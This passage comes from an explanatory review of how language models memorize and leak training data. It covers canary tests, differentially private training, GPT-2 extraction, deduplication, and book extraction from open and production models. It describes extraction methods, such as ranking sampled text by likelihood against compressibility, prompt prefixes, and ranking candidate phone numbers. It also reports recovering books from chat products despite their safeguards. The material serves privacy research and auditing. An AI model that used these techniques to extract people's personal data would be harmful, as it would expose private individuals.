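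This result applies to a common form of fine-tuning in which the loss covers only the model's answer. The 2019 models were trained to predict all of their training text, including the canary. The study also does not show that visible secrets are safe in general. When the input contained the code in an encoded form, exposure was generally between the two extremes.

The scores also depended on when the model saw the canaries. The researchers showed it each hidden-code canary eight times, all within the first, middle or last fifth of training. They also compared a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, with one that shrinks towards the end.

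| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Shrinking | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

When the learning rate was constant, the model had less time to forget the later canaries, but when the rate shrank during training, the last updates were probably too small to store much. An auditor who inserted canaries only at the end of a run with a shrinking rate would find almost no memorization, even though the model had memorized earlier examples.

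Canaries also affect each other. When every canary in the GPT-OSS-20B experiment appeared four times, their median exposure was 3.36. When the data also included canaries that appeared more often, those that appeared four times reached the maximum of 13.29. The study does not establish why, but the frequent canaries may teach the model to link names with codes, which would make the rarer ones easier to learn.

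This complicates the 2019 testing method, in which Carlini and colleagues suggest inserting some canaries once and others tens or thousands of times. Such a test may overstate how easily a model memorizes a secret that appears only a few times. *Unmasking the Secret Code* recommends that, before applying a result to other data, auditors vary the timing and mix of canaries and test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced.

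### Private training for a whole language model

DP-SGD can now train a complete language model, but the result is considerably less capable than a model trained without it. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy from the start. At its release it was the largest such model with publicly available parameters. Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token collection as Gemma 2, with an epsilon of at most 2. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Large batches help because the noise does not grow with the number of examples, so averaging over more examples reduces its effect.

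To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues took about a million training passages, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near matches, while every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy produced some. This test would miss a secret that a model ranks highly but does not output, so the proof is the stronger evidence.

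The proof covers only individual sequences, not people or facts. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a secret in seven sequences, the effective epsilon is 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million. The proof gives no meaningful protection to a phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages.

VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years before its release. It answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, against 40% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B and 6% for GPT-2. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without protection, their attack never recovered as many as half of the inserted values, even when each appeared 50 times. Private pretraining may have made the model more resistant, or the model may learn less from fine-tuning.

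Developers have so far applied differential privacy to larger models mainly during fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters this way. This protects only the fine-tuning data, not secrets the model may have already memorized during pretraining.

Private fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data. They asked it to write articles on the same topics and scored the claims with an automated checker. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at an epsilon of 16, and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. The original model,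 without any training on the articles, scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at the strictest setting did not measurably improve accuracy on these topics.

Test loss can hide this problem. The private models often predicted the articles' text better than the ordinary model did, but the articles they generated contained more false statements. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a private model learns a fact only if the fact appears several times in the training data. DP-SGD suppresses rare facts along with rare secrets because it has no mechanism for separating them.

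## Do large language models leak their training data in the same way?

Large language models leak training text, but mostly text that appears many times in the data. Researchers also have to look for it differently. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues tested for a secret they had planted in the training data. Someone who attacks a finished model usually has no known secret to test for, and must pick out memorized text from everything the model can generate.

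### Searching GPT-2 for unknown text

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tried this on GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained for about 12 epochs on 40 GB of web pages. They chose it because the model and its sources were already public, which limited the harm. They generated 600,000 passages, some without a prompt and some prompted with snippets of web text, and checked them for signs of memorization.

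A high probability alone was a poor sign of memorization, because GPT-2 also gives high probabilities to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to one phrase repeated over and over. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's score with a second measure of predictability, such as a smaller model's score or the passage's size after ordinary file compression. A passage that GPT-2 rates as very likely but that compresses badly is a good candidate for memorized text. Like the alternative numbers in the 2019 ranking, the second measure is meant to separate memorization from general predictability.

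They picked 1,800 passages from the top of these rankings, checked them through web searches and with OpenAI's help, and confirmed that 604 contained memorized training text. Most of it was news, log files, licences and similar material, but 46 passages named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One passage gave a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number.

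Four of the researchers, Eric Wallace, Florian Tramèr, Matthew Jagielski and Ariel Herbert-Voss, described the work in "Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?", published on the BAIR Blog on 20 December 2020. The post also showed the larger GPT-3 producing a full page of a Harry Potter novel. Simon Willison noted this example in a link post of the same title.

The 604 passages are a minimum, since how much memorized text GPT-2 produces depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-2 correctly produced the first 25 digits of pi when given "3.14159", but the first 799 when given "pi is 3.14159".

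Some of the extracted text came from a single web page, but usually with much more repetition than in the 2019 result. One page listed the same Reddit links many times. The largest GPT-2 reproduced a link that occurred 35 times on that page, which it would have trained on about 420 times over 12 epochs. The smallest version reproduced only the most frequent link, which occurred 359 times, and only when given six of the link's random characters as a hint.

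### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Researchers who have the training data can measure memorization more directly. In the usual test, they take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and have it continue by always choosing the most likely next token. The passage counts as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 words of ordinary English.

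Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used this test with prompts of up to 450 tokens. They rejected exposure as a measure because it takes thousands of generations per sequence and works only for specially constructed examples. Their main subjects were the GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on an 825 GB collection called the Pile. They deliberately included a large share of repeated passages and found three patterns:

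- A model ten times as large reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- Passages that occurred more often in the training data were easier to extract.
- The largest model reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

To test whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mainly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of GPT-Neo's completions must come from memorization.

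These percentages are far higher than for typical training text. In a random sample of long passages, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced the last 50 tokens 7% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues estimate that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the larger model but not from GPT-2.

Size also predicts memorization much better within a model family than between families. Meta's OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. OPT's training data only partly overlapped with the Pile, and Meta had removed duplicates from it. The researchers could not determine whether removing duplicates or the different mix of data explained the gap.

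### Removing duplicates

Language models disproportionately reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once.

Deleting repeated text before training reduces leakage. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on their deduplicated data produced memorized text a tenth as often. Kandpal and colleagues tested two of those models and measured a reduction by a factor of about 20.

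How much deduplication helps depends on how thorough it is. In the 2022 tests by Carlini and colleagues, it cut extraction from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data. It did not help with passages that occurred hundreds of times, probably because some near-copies survived. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found that deduplication reduced total extraction only slightly in the Pythia models, and attributed this to a deduplication method that was too coarse.

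Deduplication is also a weaker defence for secrets than for long passages. The exact-match method that Lee and colleagues used deletes repeated strings of at least 50 tokens, so a phone number that appears on twenty pages, with different text around it each time, would remain on all twenty.

### What developers report

Some developers publish memorization tests of their own models. For its 2023 report on PaLM 2, Google planted canaries in the training data, as in the 2019 work. For later reports, including those on Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2, it instead sampled passages from the training data and applied the 50-token test, then ran an automated tool over the memorized passages to flag personal information.

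The reported figures have fallen. *Gemma* (2024) describes some memorized text that the tool flagged as potentially personal. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that the model memorized less than 0.1% of sampled text, and that 0.00026% of the memorized data contained lower-severity personal information. If the second figure is a share of memorized passages, it means about one in 385,000, and finding one would have taken a sample of more than 385 million passages. The figure may instead be a share of all the sampled text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) both report no personal information in memorized output.

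A result of zero does not rule out leaks. For Gemini 2.5, Google sampled more than 700,000 documents. If the model had memorized 0.1% of them, the tool would have checked about 700 passages, and finding nothing in 700 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. The test also looks only for long matches. Google counts near-copies as well as exact ones, and the first two Gemma reports allow a difference of up to 10%, but a passage would not count if the model got a phone number right and many of the words around it wrong.

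Counting near-copies as well as exact copies can considerably raise the amount of training data found to be extractable. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. They could extract 1.42% of the passages word for word, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences.

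### Whole books

The 50-token test gives a yes-or-no answer from one attempt, but chat models usually choose words partly at random, so their output varies. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) instead calculates the probability p that a model will produce the exact continuation. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The paper relates this number of attempts to the 2019 canary's rank.

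In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and counted a 50-token continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. That is a demanding standard because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

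Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. When the researchers gave it only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced an almost perfect copy of the whole text.

Companies' chat products have safeguards against this kind of copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in August and September 2025 that recovered 95.8% of the same book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of the paper's experiments recovered 10% or less of a book.

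### Comparing with text the model never saw

A model can produce text that matches its training data without having memorized it. A chat model asked to repeat a sentence will usually do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Short matches are also weak evidence of memorization, because a fluent model can often guess the next few words. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises a study that reported memorization of up to 85–90% of a book. The study counted matches as short as five words, and its prompts contained summaries of the text being extracted.

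The 2019 experiments avoided this problem because every alternative number was as plausible as the canary. Real text doesn't come with a set of equally plausible alternatives, so *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the closest available substitute, similar text that the model cannot have trained on.

For OLMo 2 32B, they took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends. They matched these with 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They then gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 10 or the next 50.

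| Length of continuation | Reproduced, training passages | False-positive rate from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the false-positive rate is about 24% of the rate for training passages. Predictability alone would therefore produce roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions, although the comparison can't identify which ones. At 50 tokens, the false-positive rate is close to zero. It comes from a single supposedly unseen passage, which the researchers found had probably been in the training data.

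The same comparison can test an individual passage. The researchers calculate the probability of its continuation, do the same for N unseen passages, and compute

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

This is close to estimating exposure from a random sample of alternatives. With 5,000 unseen passages, the p-value cannot fall below 1/5,001, which corresponds to an exposure of about 12.3.

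Longer continuations provided more evidence of memorization, even though the model reproduced them less often. With a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and after subtracting the expected false positives, Cooper and colleagues found memorization in 2.64% of the 50-token continuations and 1.06% of the 10-token ones. Many unseen 10-token continuations are easy to predict, so a training passage has to score extremely high to stand out.

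The p-value is reliable only to the extent that the two groups match, and articles from 2024 may differ from earlier ones in subject or style. New text can also quote old text, which usually makes the test too conservative because it raises the score a passage must exceed.

### Memorized but too unlikely to appear

For individual books, the researchers compared each one with a later book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training data cutoff. For example, they compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing the later book's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They set the threshold at the highest score among the remaining 50-token continuations in the later book, and counted any continuation in the earlier book that scored higher as memorized.

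For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They are so small because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A threshold of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average of about 38% per token, and the model did not reach that level anywhere in the later books once the quotations were removed. By this standard, the memorized share was 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model had memorized almost none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

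Much of this text would never appear in practice. A continuation with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word, or at least 18.7% allowing small differences. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and a realistic number of attempts would produce it.

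The book thresholds are less rigorous than the Wikipedia test. Each depends on the highest score in one comparison book, so it has no known false-positive rate, and a different book could have given a different threshold. But the gap between memorized and extractable text is so large that a moderate change in the threshold would not remove it.

### What this means for personal data

A bestseller appears in many copies and is widely quoted on the web, while most people's phone numbers appear rarely or not at all. The book results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model will reveal an ordinary person's details. The evidence is fairly reassuring for text that occurs only once in a large training set. Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the models they studied rarely memorized such text.

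Fine-tuning is riskier, because the dataset is smaller and the model may train on it several times. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, attacked models fine-tuned to handle tasks such as restaurant and travel bookings. These models keep a structured record of each request, which can include names, times and phone numbers. When the attacker had no part of a record, up to 67% of the individual details in the attack's highest-ranked outputs matched the training data, as did up to 26% of complete records. When the attacker already had part of a record, the best results were 100% for individual details and just over 70% for complete records.

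Those figures probably overstate the privacy loss. A booking model could correctly guess some of the details, such as a type of food or a part of town, without having memorized any particular customer. Comparing the results with unseen bookings, as in the Wikipedia test, would show how many of the matches are real leaks.

Personal numbers also need a different test from prose. Ten matching tokens of ordinary English are weak evidence of memorization, but a random nine-digit number would match by luck only once in a billion tries. Anyone who can see a model's probabilities, as they can with any model they download, can also rank possible phone numbers by likelihood, the way Carlini and colleagues ranked nine-digit numbers in 2019. Ranking may make a secret easy to find even when it is too unlikely to appear in sampled output.

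This matters for European data protection law, which doesn't apply to anonymous information. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It qualifies only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. A developer who relied only on the 50-token test would have trouble showing this, because the test doesn't cover ranking or short secrets in altered text.

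Courts have disagreed on a related copyright question, whether a model itself contains a copy of a work. A German court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of its training images. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to decide that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract.
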